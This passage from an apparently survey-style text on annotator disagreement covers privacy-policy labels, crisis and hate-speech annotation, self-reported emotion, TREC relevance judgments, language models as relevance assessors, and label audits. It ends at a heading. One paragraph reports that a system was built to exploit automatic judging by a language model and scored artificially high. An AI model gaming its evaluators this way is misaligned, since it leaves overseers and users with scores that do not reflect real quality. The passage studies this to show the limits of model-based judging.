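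The experts, students and crowd workers understood certain collection and deletion practices in much the same way, but they differed considerably over other passages, particularly those about sharing data. The experts' answers differed from those of the other two groups, and people also disagreed within groups, including the experts. Reidenberg and colleagues blame ambiguous wording, and argue that policies that mislead the public in this way could count as legally unfair and deceptive.

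Five of these researchers later worked on OPP-115, where the students agreed about as well on Third Party as on First Party. The two results are compatible because OPP-115's category labels record whether a paragraph is about sharing, while Reidenberg and colleagues asked what the policy says about sharing. Two readers can agree that a paragraph is about "trusted partners" receiving data but disagree about whether it permits the company to give them an email address. The kappa of 0.76 therefore shows that the students recognised the topic fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure whether they agreed on what the company may do.

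The experts' disagreement also makes it unlikely that most disputes about sharing come from mistakes, because an expert who rereads "affiliates" still doesn't know which companies it includes.

### A person's own risk or somebody else's

In a social media post, the first party is the author and a third party is anyone the author writes about or quotes. Several datasets of posts about suicide and abuse need a rule for labeling a message from someone worried about a friend.

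For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had mental health professionals label 600 test posts for seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence. The annotators labelled only the poster's own experiences. "My friend was choked by her husband" therefore gets no domestic violence label, although it describes domestic violence.

*RSD-15K* (2025) sorts posts into four classes of suicide risk. Its annotators put posts expressing concern about another person's risk in "Indicator", the class for posts that show no risk. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses a similar four-level scale for 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. It puts concerned reports about others in the lowest level, which calls only for making sure that support resources are available. This is reasonable if the label is meant to measure the poster's own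 risk, but a post about a friend who has just said goodbye would also get the lowest level, even though it may describe an emergency.

Another solution is to leave out a class that causes difficulty. Clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) to grade suicide risk. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) started with 500 labelled users and removed the 52 in a class called Suicide Indication, for people who use the language of risk without showing active symptoms. Such users may mention the suicide of a loved one out of empathy with another poster. But the scale counts losing a loved one to suicide as a risk indicator, so a sentence about somebody else can also be evidence about its author.

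Clinicians can apply rules like these very consistently. Krishnan and colleagues had three psychiatrists label 20 posts independently, and no two psychiatrists differed by more than one level on any post. With so few posts, this result mainly shows that the written rules are clear. Agreement among psychiatrists can't show that a worried friend's message belongs at the bottom of the scale.

The choice of rule also affects how well systems appear to perform. Krishnan and colleagues stress that the harmfulness of a text and the risk to its author are "not interchangeable constructs". They tested OpenAI's moderation service, which is built to flag harmful content, against the psychiatrist's labels. On the lowest level its F1 was about 0.4, against 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model given the psychiatrist's definitions in its prompt. Some of that gap may reflect ability, but Krishnan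 and colleagues acknowledge that they were scoring the moderation service on a task it was not designed for.

### Hateful words used or quoted

Philosophers distinguish between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it, as does a report that Dan said "bananas". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to replies that oppose hate or misinformation. In one of its pairs of comments, the first writer claims that Jews are born greedy, and the second mentions this slander without asserting it, replying that it comes from medieval stereotypes.

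Quotation marks would make it easy to tell a quoted claim from the writer's own, but people often omit them online. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest sequence of words shared by a reply and the original statement averaged 3.4 words. An annotator or a filter that relies on vocabulary may therefore attribute the hateful claim to the person rejecting it.

Language models in 2024 often made this error. When asked whether hateful language was used or mentioned, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the hate-related replies for uses. When asked to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of them. Mistakes on the two tasks tended to occur together. Across hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it had misjudged the distinction, compared with 4.5% of those it had judged correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. These rates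 are now of historical interest, but the problem still affects answer keys because human annotators also need the distinction explained.

It is less clear how much mention matters in ordinary conversation. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity of replies opposing hate on Reddit. The researchers suspected that quoted slurs were inflating it, so they deleted all block quotes, replaced common slurs with "person" and measured again. The results hardly changed, and they concluded that mentions were too rare to explain the toxicity. Some people who oppose hate are evidently abusive themselves. However, this method catches only marked quotations and listed slurs, so it would miss a reply that repeats a hateful claim in ordinary words, as many of the examples from Gligorić and colleagues do.

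A guideline can settle most of these cases, because the full comment usually shows whether the writer endorses the words. For example, it could tell annotators to label a comment as hateful only if its author endorses the hateful claim. This rule is harder to apply when somebody posts a hateful quotation and adds nothing. Separately, people disagree about whether a slur harms readers even when the writer condemns it. A platform that bans a slur in all contexts judges the text regardless of the author's intention.

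### An emotion as the author reports it or as others see it

When a post quotes hate speech, most of the evidence for the author's position is in the text, but the text can contain much less evidence of the author's emotions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six outside annotators then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

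Li and colleagues compared the outsiders' majority labels with the post authors' own labels and found kappas between 0 and 0.45 for individual emotions. Measured against the authors' labels, the average F1 was 0.32 for annotators who resembled the author and 0.28 for those who did not. Five language models, also combined by majority vote, reached 0.40. Agreement was high when a post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you". It was low for a post that introduced a pet called Toki with a smiley and the words "He's a ringneck dove". The author had chosen love, excitement and optimism, none of which the text names.

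The authors' labels are also an imperfect record of what they felt. Posts could be up to a year old, so some authors relied on memory. They were asked which emotions the post expressed, which isn't quite the same as what they felt when writing it. Some called a post neutral although its wording was clearly emotional. Li and colleagues suspected that certain labels were careless but kept them because nobody else could verify them.

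Recordings of speech show that it matters a lot when people report their feelings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares speakers' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings on scales of *valence* (negative to positive) and *activation* (calm to excited). It measures agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

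| Recordings | When speakers rated themselves | Valence | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, unscripted monologues | Straight after speaking | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| IEMOCAP, acted conversations | After watching the recording | 0.78 | 0.56 |

El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. Speakers who watch a recording of themselves see and hear the same things an observer would, so they may partly be rating themselves as an observer would. The acting probably matters too, since actors try to make emotions visible. The MuSE observers also rated short segments, while the speakers rated whole monologues, but averaging the observers' ratings over each monologue didn't bring them closer to the speakers' ratings of activation.

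The same system can therefore look competent or useless depending on who supplied the labels. El-Tawil and colleagues trained a speech model on observers' labels from podcasts and tested it on MuSE. For activation, it scored 0.48 against observers' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Valence predictions matched the speakers' labels better, especially when the topic mattered to the speaker. A language model's valence ratings reached 0.8 against the speakers' own on the monologues with the highest estimated personal significance, but were close to zero on those with low significance. The best-scoring language model also produced the significance estimates, and El-Tawil and colleagues checked only a tenth of them by hand, so this result needs confirmation with human judgements of significance.

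Some emotions are easier for others to recognise. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, invited people to chat with what they believed was an automated customer service agent. A person was actually typing the replies and steering the conversation towards a good or bad mood. Participants later labelled the emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from those of outside annotators. The two sets matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger, perhaps because customers tend to put gratitude and anger into words.

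### What a better guideline can settle

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may disagree because they lack knowledge, because the language is ambiguous or because their preferences differ, and that each cause needs a different remedy. Lack of knowledge is the easiest to fix. If the annotation tool displayed the whole section and explained "SCEA" and "PIN", no annotator would mistake Sony for an outside firm, and fewer would have to guess what a heading refers to. Annotators who learned these facts would change their labels and could explain why.

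In other cases, a guideline only picks one of several reasonable answers. Take the sentence "We share your email address with advertisers." One rule might require First Party whenever a passage implies collection, which gives {First Party, Third Party}. Another might require an explicit statement, which gives {Third Party}. Suppose a system follows the explicit rule and the key follows the implied one. On a set of such sentences, all the system's labels are in the key, but it finds only half of the key's labels:

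F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A system that follows the implied rule also scores 0.67 against a key built on the explicit rule, with precision and recall swapped. Both scores are low only because the system and the key follow different rules. Each system would score 1.0 against a key built on its own rule.

Even an arbitrary rule for separating first parties from third parties can be sensible if it suits the purpose of the labels. Excluding a friend's crisis makes sense when testing whether a chatbot notices that its own user is in danger, but it would remove the messages that a service for worried friends and relatives needs to recognise. Treating affiliates as first parties may suit a company checking its compliance with advertising rules, but not a reader who wants to know how many companies will receive an email address. Anyone who reuses the labels needs to know which rule produced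 them, and they can't tell from a category name such as "Third Party" or "no crisis".

Guidelines can't supply facts that the text leaves out, such as what the owner of the dove felt. A benchmark maker has to ask the owner or change the question to what most readers would perceive. Outside annotators are the right people to ask about perceived emotion, and Li and colleagues accept them for tasks such as detecting toxic language, where readers' reactions matter. Similarly, the cookie sentence doesn't say whether the site, an advertiser or both placed the cookies, and only the company knows. A rule telling annotators to mark First Party in such cases would make their labels consistent, but they still wouldn't know who placed the cookies.

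## Relevance that depends on context

The cookie sentence in OPP-115 is hard to label because it leaves out a fact. A search result can be hard to label even when no fact is missing, because the right label depends on who is searching and what they need.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had two researchers grade passages for the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" and describe the searcher they had in mind. (Dysarthria is difficulty speaking because of weak or poorly controlled muscles.) One researcher imagined someone whose sibling has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knows the medical terms and needs only the specific types of dysarthria linked to the condition. The first was about as generous as annotators usually were, while the second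 graded nearly every passage as irrelevant. Fleiss' kappa for the query, calculated from both researchers' grades and the benchmark's original labels, was 0.06.

Neither annotator made a mistake, because relevance depends on the reader's need and situation as well as on the item. A plain introduction to speech problems helps the sibling but wastes the specialist's time, so the same document can correctly receive two different labels. An answer key that stores only the query, the document and the grade omits the information that would explain the difference.

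Even when the need is clear, relevance can depend on the situation the annotator assumes. For the query "do goldfish grow", some passages contained the answer but referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". An annotator could mark such a passage as perfectly relevant if they assumed that the search engine had found a text about goldfish, but not if they judged the passage on its own.

### How a search test collection is made

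According to *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008), the first recorded test of retrieval systems, in the early 1950s, collapsed because two competing groups disagreed about which documents were relevant. In the following years, researchers at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, developed the method that search evaluation still uses, with fixed sets of documents and questions and human judgements of relevance. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has applied this method to large collections since 1992.

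The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An assessor writes a *topic*, typically a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative that explains what would count as relevant.
2. The participating systems each return a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for the topic.
3. The organisers merge the top documents from all the lists, for example the first 100 from each, into a *pool* without duplicates.
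4. An assessor reads the pool and labels every document in it. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

One assessor normally judges the whole pool for a topic, so the answer key contains one person's reading of one need. Voorhees's NIST slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, list the method's simplifying assumptions: one set of judgements represents all users, the need stays the same throughout the search, and a document's relevance doesn't depend on what the searcher has already read.

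### Voorhees's experiment

Critics objected that labels vary too much between people to support a fair test. Voorhees (2000) tested this objection in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, using topics from the fourth TREC, 48 of which had three independent sets of judgements. The primary assessor for each topic had judged the full pool of documents. Two secondary assessors then judged a sample of up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had called relevant and up to 200 that he or she had rejected. According to NIST, fourteen assessors took part.

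The assessors agreed only partly. *Overlap*, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of documents that both assessors called relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.49 for pairs of assessors. If two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and their overlap is 0.45, they have only about 62 in common.

Voorhees then tested whether this affected comparisons between systems. Choosing one of the three assessors for each of 48 topics gives 3^48 possible answer keys, or about 8 × 10^22. Voorhees scored the TREC systems against a sample of these keys and against keys that combined the assessors' opinions, such as one that counted a document as relevant only if all three did.

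The score was *mean average precision*, which is a system's average precision on each topic, averaged over all topics. Average precision for one topic is the mean of the list's precision at each rank where a relevant document appears. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

Researchers often compare two rankings of systems using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. NIST reports a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings from different keys, which means about 3% of pairs changed places ((1 − 0.938) / 2 = 0.031). Voorhees got similar results with other topics, measures and types of assessor, and with judgements by groups.

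The scores themselves changed with the assessor, so Voorhees defended only comparisons between systems on the same collection. She warned against treating an absolute score as meaningful or comparing scores from different collections.

### Why the ranking could survive

A strict assessor marks fewer documents as relevant, which tends to shift every system's score in the same direction without changing the systems' order. Averaging over topics removes much of the remaining variation. Suppose replacing the assessor changes the difference between two systems' scores by a random amount, typically 0.10 on a single topic. If these changes are independent across topics, the typical change in the mean difference over 48 topics is 0.10 / √48, or about 0.014. A lead of 0.05 would then almost always survive a change of assessors, while a lead of 0.01 would disappear about one time in four.

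This calculation assumes that the disagreements are unrelated to the systems. If the new assessors all preferred technical articles to introductions, a system that puts technical articles first would gain on many topics, and averaging wouldn't remove its advantage. Voorhees's result comes from the systems and assessors of the 1990s, so researchers have had to check it again as both changed.

### Later re-assessments

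Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, re-examined a collection from the late 1990s. They worried that neural systems might find relevant documents missing from the original pool, so they had assessors judge new pools. Systems ranked almost identically under the old and expanded keys, with tau above 0.99. This result is reassuring about missing labels, but it doesn't show what happens when a different person judges the same documents.

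Parry and colleagues did test that, on a collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Its 43 topics are Bing queries without a description or narrative, and its labels have four grades. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged the collection, with two judging each topic. Fleiss' kappa between the old and new labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across groups of topics on four grades, and from 0.31 to 0.44 when the grades were reduced to relevant or irrelevant.

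Parry and colleagues nevertheless found a mean tau of 0.897 between the rankings of systems, so only about one pair in twenty changed order. Keyword search systems kept their positions, but systems that used GPT-4o to reorder a keyword search engine's results fell significantly under the new labels. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also shifted more than most. Parry and colleagues set out to test whether heavy use of this collection has led newer systems to adapt to the opinions of its original assessors, and the pattern fits that explanation. For the GPT-4o systems, however, they think the likelier cause is sensitivity to the order in which the model reads the results.

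### Three languages, two assessors

*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney et al., 2023) reports a re-assessment in which the ranking was less stable. In NeuCLIR, systems receive a query in English and search news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. Assessors imagined writing a report on the topic and graded an article "Very Valuable" if its information belonged in the opening paragraph, "Somewhat Valuable" if it belonged elsewhere in the report, "Not that Valuable" if it belonged in a footnote at most, and otherwise "Not Relevant". A second assessor judged the same pool of articles for 28 combinations of topic and language.

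The overlap figures below are calculated from the published label counts. The last row compares the rankings of systems by nDCG@20, which is higher when a system puts highly graded documents near the top of its first twenty results.

| | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics judged twice | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Kappa, four grades | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Kappa, bottom two grades merged | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
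| Kappa, relevant or not | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Kappa, neighbouring grades count as equal | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Overlap of relevant documents | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Kendall's tau between system rankings | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Lawrie and colleagues merged the bottom two grades for scoring because assessors often disagreed about which of the two applied. Merging them raised kappa for Persian and Russian but lowered it for Chinese, although the paper's text reports a rise for Chinese too. Raw agreement on the Chinese articles rose from 89% to 93%, but chance agreement rose more, from 76% to 89%, because the merged grade covered so many articles. The remaining disagreements were over the top grades. The official assessors had called 338 Chinese articles "Very Valuable", and the second assessors agreed about only 20 of them.

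For Chinese and Russian, the overlap is close to what Voorhees found, but for Persian it is much lower. Of the 126 Persian articles that at least one assessor put in the top two grades, both assessors put only 11 there. Merging grades can't help much with Persian, because the assessors disagreed about which articles were worth using at all.

The Persian ranking also changed most. A tau of 0.65 means that roughly one pair of systems in six switched places. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the order of systems may not change much with a different assessor, but note that chance has more influence with so few topics. In the earlier calculation, averaging over eight topics instead of 48 would raise the typical change from 0.014 to 0.035. We therefore can't tell from the Persian result how much of the change in ranking came from the assessors' different readings and how much from the small number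 of topics.

### How much of a conversation the annotator sees

In a conversation, the earlier turns contain part of what the user needs. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took replies from 40 dialogues in which one person recommends films to another, and showed annotators none, some or all of the preceding conversation. Three annotators in each condition judged whether the reply was relevant to the request. Others, who also saw the next message from the person asking, rated how useful the reply was to that person on a three-point scale.

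| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Annotators who didn't see the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant, probably because they had no reason to object. A thriller looks like a reasonable suggestion to someone who doesn't know that the user asked for a comedy. Annotators agreed more about relevance when they had more context, but they agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full conversation. If a reply suggested a film the user had already mentioned, and the user then promised to watch it, annotators had to decide whether the reply was useless because it added nothing or useful because the user seemed pleased.

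Adding context changed the labels themselves as well as how often annotators agreed. Annotators gave 61% of replies the same relevance label with no context as with full context, but only 15% the same usefulness label. Random choices among three labels would match more often than that, so the extra turns must have shifted the usefulness labels in a consistent direction. Forty dialogues are too few for precise estimates, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

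As a shorter alternative to the full conversation, Siro and colleagues also showed annotators only the reply and the user's first request for a film, found by a simple search for phrases such as "looking for". Kappa rose to 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with any amount of conversation. With a version of the request written by GPT-4, it was only 0.51 and 0.53. The short request works well here because these users seldom changed their minds. It would mislead annotators if a user started by asking for comedies and ended up wanting a documentary. The study has no ratings from the users themselves, so it can't show which amount of context produced the right labels.

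For toxic comments, context seems to matter less often. *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (Pavlopoulos et al., 2020) examined discussions between Wikipedia editors. Some annotators saw only the comment, and others also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Context made some comments seem more toxic and others less. In one experiment, about 5% of comments received the opposite label when annotators didn't see the context. Giving the context to classifiers did not improve them.

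The difference from the film dialogues makes sense because nobody can tell whether a film suits a request without knowing the request, whereas many insults are recognisable on their own. The comments that do depend on context include some of the hardest to moderate, such as a reply that quotes a slur to reject it. One previous comment may also be too little context to recognise a running joke or a long campaign against one person.

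### The searcher and the outside assessor

Siro and colleagues separated relevance from usefulness because a film can match the requested genre and still star an actor the user can't stand. Only the user knows that. Saracevic distinguishes four kinds of people who have supplied relevance labels:

- the person who asked the question
- a specialist in the subject who stands in for that person
- an information professional, such as a librarian, who knows the process but not necessarily the subject
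- a bystander, such as a student hired for the task

Researchers have used the first kind of judge, the person who has the information need, least often because such people are the hardest to recruit. The second series of early Cranfield tests shows how much effort this takes. The researchers asked people who had recently published aeronautics papers for the questions behind their work, then had them judge how relevant references were to those questions. Students also screened some of the documents, so even these judgments didn't come entirely from the people who had the need.

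TREC assessors are partly in the searcher's position when they judge topics they wrote themselves. Many NeuCLIR labels came from assessors who had not written the topic, because a topic written by an assessor for one language went to a different assessor for the others. The second assessor had only the written topic to work from.

An outside assessor has to guess at whatever a description leaves out. The annotators' comments in *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) give examples of these guesses. BenchBrowser is a search tool for checking whether existing benchmarks cover a particular use of a language model. The user describes the use, and the tool retrieves matching test questions. Ten language-processing practitioners graded the results as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, with three judging each question.

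For the use "Learn Differential Equations", the tool retrieved a question in Spanish asking for the antiderivative of (x + 1)(2x − 1). One annotator called it relevant because solving differential equations requires antiderivatives, but another called it irrelevant because it tested translation and general mathematics. For "Detecting emotional support in conversations", the tool retrieved a question about whether the last message in a group chat was negative, neutral or positive. One annotator accepted this as a test of detecting emotions, but another said that recognising an emotion is not the same as recognising support.

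Both sides can be right, each for a different user. A developer who wants a model to tutor first-year students would probably keep the antiderivative question, while one who needs a model to solve equations in physics might find it too easy to be informative. A longer description of the intended use would settle the disagreement, but a closer reading of the short one would not.

Fleiss' kappa for these judgements ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 across five groups of uses. It was lowest for the group whose results annotators rated most relevant (a mean of 0.96 out of 1), partly because they rarely gave any grade other than "relevant". Diddee and colleagues found that most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", and they attribute these to differences in strictness. The written comments suggest that the sharper disagreements also arose because annotators had different ideas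 of what the user wanted to test.

Writing out the information need doesn't remove all disagreement between annotators. Parry and colleagues gave annotators fixed narratives describing the need behind three queries, one each with low, average and high agreement in earlier judgments. The query with the lowest agreement before still had the lowest. They conclude that the wording of the query was the main source of disagreement, although three queries are weak evidence for a general rule.

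Search companies can sometimes ask searchers directly whether a result is relevant. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, presented in 2024. They collected careful feedback from real searchers and used it as the standard for judging everyone else's labels, including those of hired assessors. Under this standard, an assessor who disagrees with the searcher is wrong about that search, however reasonable the label looks. The label has a clear meaning, but it applies only to that searcher's need, because someone else who types the same words may want something different.

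### Labels that depend on a person's role

At work, the right label can depend on a person's job as well as on the task. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents shared by several coworkers keep information where it belongs. It builds on *contextual integrity*, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, it may be appropriate for the human resources department to know about an employee's medical appointment, while a colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11.

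Each fact in the benchmark's 265 scenarios therefore has two kinds of label. *Appropriateness* records whether the agents should use the fact for the task, and *visibility* records which people may access it. In one group of scenarios, a hospital coordinator decides whether to discharge a patient. If the doctor reports that the patient is unstable, the patient stays, and the doctor's report is the only appropriate fact. If the patient is stable, the decision also depends on whether the patient can walk unaided and has help at home. So information about the patient's family can be appropriate in one scenario and inappropriate in another, even though the policy, people and type of information are the same.

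To check the benchmark's labels, Gupta and colleagues had three people answer 600 questions about visibility. The three agreed with one another 93.5% of the time (kappa 0.82). The benchmark's labels matched the majority answer on 80.6% of the questions that had a clear majority, but kappa was only 0.37.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the benchmark's rule of always marking a fact as visible to the person who supplied it and to the person carrying out the task. Because the benchmark's answer to these questions never varies, kappa is 0 however often people agree with it. On 206 questions where the label required a judgement about someone's role, agreement was 83.5% and kappa was 0.64.

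This accounts for much of the gap between 80.6% and 0.37, but people also rejected some of the labels the rule produced. On 16.4% of the questions it decided, the majority thought the person would not realistically know the fact. Agreement was almost the same in the two groups, 83.6% and 83.5%. The overall figure of 80.6% is lower than both, which implies that people and the benchmark agreed less on other questions.

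For appropriateness, the PiSAs labels matched the majority of annotators on 86.5% of facts, with a kappa of 0.73. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority accepted a fact that the benchmark forbids, often because it was useful, even though it came with a private detail. The benchmark counts an agent's use of such a fact as a privacy violation, but most annotators would not have. PiSAs measures compliance with a strict policy, which may be what a hospital wants, but the violation rate would be somewhat lower if ordinary readers had chosen the labels.

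### Language models as relevance assessors

Human assessors are slow and expensive, and search researchers have argued since about 2023 over whether language models can replace them. Thomas and colleagues make a strong case that they can. They used the searchers' feedback to choose a model and a prompt, and found that the model's labels were as accurate as human assessors' labels and as useful for identifying the best systems. If hired assessors are only guessing what the searcher needs, it is reasonable to replace them with a model that predicts it equally well.

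*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's human judges on a related task. The comparison covered 45 systems, built by the track's participants, that answer questions and cite sources. For each sentence of an answer, judges decided whether the first passage it cited gave full, partial or no support. The budget didn't allow for checking the other citations.

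On 22 topics, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They chose the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of 6,742 cases, for a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, and often chose partial support where the human judge chose none. As in Voorhees's experiment, much of the disagreement cancelled out when the labels were averaged into a score for each system. The human and GPT-4o rankings of systems were close, with a tau of 0.88 for citation precision and 0.89 for citation recall. Agreement was weaker for the scores of individual systems on individual topics, with a tau of only 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall.

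On another 14 topics, human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. Some judges may have noticed evidence they would otherwise have overlooked, and others may have deferred to the model. The study can't separate these effects from each other or from the change in topics. The rankings matched less closely despite the higher agreement, with tau falling to 0.79 for precision and 0.82 for recall.

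Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 disputed cases to an independent human judge. On the topics judged from scratch, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage or relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o had confused police with security specialists and overlooked claims at the end of a sentence. The result favours GPT-4o, but it depends on one person, who gave "full support" to half of the disputed cases, so part of the agreement may come from shared leniency.

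Another model, Llama 3.1, judged the same disputed cases and agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the original judges (a kappa of 0.60 against −0.20). This suggests that a second model used as a check may only reproduce the first one's tendencies. When the systems under test contain similar models, a system may also score well because it shares the judging model's errors. When a model writes the answer key, a system that is more accurate than the model loses points wherever the two differ.

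Clarke and Dietz made these objections in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, a reply to researchers who had concluded from TREC 2024 that models could take over relevance assessment. Clarke and Dietz had entered a system designed to exploit automatic judging, and it received an artificially high score. A close match between human and model rankings on ordinary entries therefore doesn't show that the model's judgments will stay reliable once participants build systems to exploit them.

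GPT-4o is now old, and newer models probably make fewer reading errors. Accuracy also depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues used two inexpensive models to check whether an agent's output contained a specific fact, and the models' combined answers matched human majorities in 88.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.78. They also excluded models from the families they were testing, which reduces the risk of shared errors. Whether a text contains a fact can be judged from the text, and the same is largely true of whether a source supports a citation, so success on either task is weak evidence that a model can judge what a searcher wants.

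The BenchBrowser study comes closer to that question. For uses drawn from everyday applications, the practitioners and GPT-5 mini gave almost the same average relevance (0.74 and 0.75), though their judgements of individual items were only moderately correlated (0.50). For uses that Diddee and colleagues condensed from the purposes of existing benchmarks, the practitioners' average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88. Diddee and colleagues attribute this gap to a few descriptions that were too short to convey the specialised tests they were based on. The practitioners read these descriptions narrowly and the model read them broadly, and neither could ask the user which reading was right.

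Thomas and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty by checking the model against labels from the people who did the searching. They need those labels because simple rewordings of the prompt changed the model's accuracy unpredictably.

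## Assessor mistakes and the audits that find them

Two annotators can give opposite relevance labels and both be right, but other labels are wrong because an annotator missed half a sentence or mistook one kind of snake for another. Researchers look for such mistakes with an *audit*, a second review of the labels in an existing answer key. Reviewing every label takes about as much work as the first round of labelling, so auditors increasingly use models to pick out suspect labels and have people check only those. This saves a great deal of work, but the auditors miss any mistake the models don't flag.

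### How mistakes arise

Where an item can carry several labels, annotators often overlook one. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from Incidents1M, a collection of over a million photographs that crowd workers had labelled for 43 kinds of disaster and accident. Two models described 100,000 of the photographs, and a third checked which incidents the descriptions mentioned. When the researchers inspected cases where the descriptions and labels disagreed, they found bicycle accidents that the crowd workers had missed. The scoring had counted the models' correct descriptions of these accidents as errors.

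The same inspection turned up near-identical items with opposite labels. Two photographs each showed a small, contained outdoor fire, but the crowd workers had labelled only one of them "on fire". Either label looks acceptable alone, because a campfire is a fire but hardly an emergency. An auditor would probably accept both labels when reviewing the photographs one at a time, and would notice the conflict only by comparing similar items.

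Other labels name the wrong class. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the 50,000 photographs in its validation set, on which researchers usually report accuracy. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, an error any careful person could have corrected. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

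Annotators of text can also pick the wrong class. For the UKP collection, crowd workers labelled sentences on eight controversial topics as arguments for, arguments against or no argument. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these sentences as examples for use in prompts. One that it lists as an argument for the minimum wage reads, "Milton Friedman called them a form of discrimination against low-skilled workers". This is an argument against the minimum wage, so either the crowd workers mislabelled it or someone reversed the label when copying the example.

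An assessor can also get the topic right but the level of detail wrong. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) checked the privacy policies of 91 online shops against the PDPL, Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Two researchers answered four questions about each policy, including whether users could have their data destroyed. One policy offered to remove the details of users who disagreed with changes to the policy. The researchers recorded this as a general right to have data destroyed, but OpenAI's GPT-5, which answered the same questions, identified the condition.

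Finer categories produce more disagreement of this kind. *Decoding the Legalese* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to extract structured data from 10,000 privacy policies. For 100 mentions of personal data, a human evaluator chose the same broad category as the model 82 times, but the same specific data type only 65 times.

Long documents give annotators more chances to miss something. In the PDPL study, two experienced researchers independently coded nearly all the policies, about ten a day, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed on an answer. Four wrong answers remained. One of the policies involved was 5,930 words long, about three times the average. Another was split into 26 folding menus, and the browser's search function could not find the text in them until someone opened them. One retention period appeared in an introduction, where readers would not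 expect it, and another policy spread its retention statements over twelve sections.

Fatigue may have contributed, but the study can't separate its effect from that of length. To do that, researchers would have to put the same passage near the start of a session for some annotators and near the end for others. Fatigue may also have affected the students who annotated OPP-115, since they also read long policies from start to finish. If they tired, the key would omit practices described near the end of a policy more often than those near the start.

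### How often annotators make mistakes

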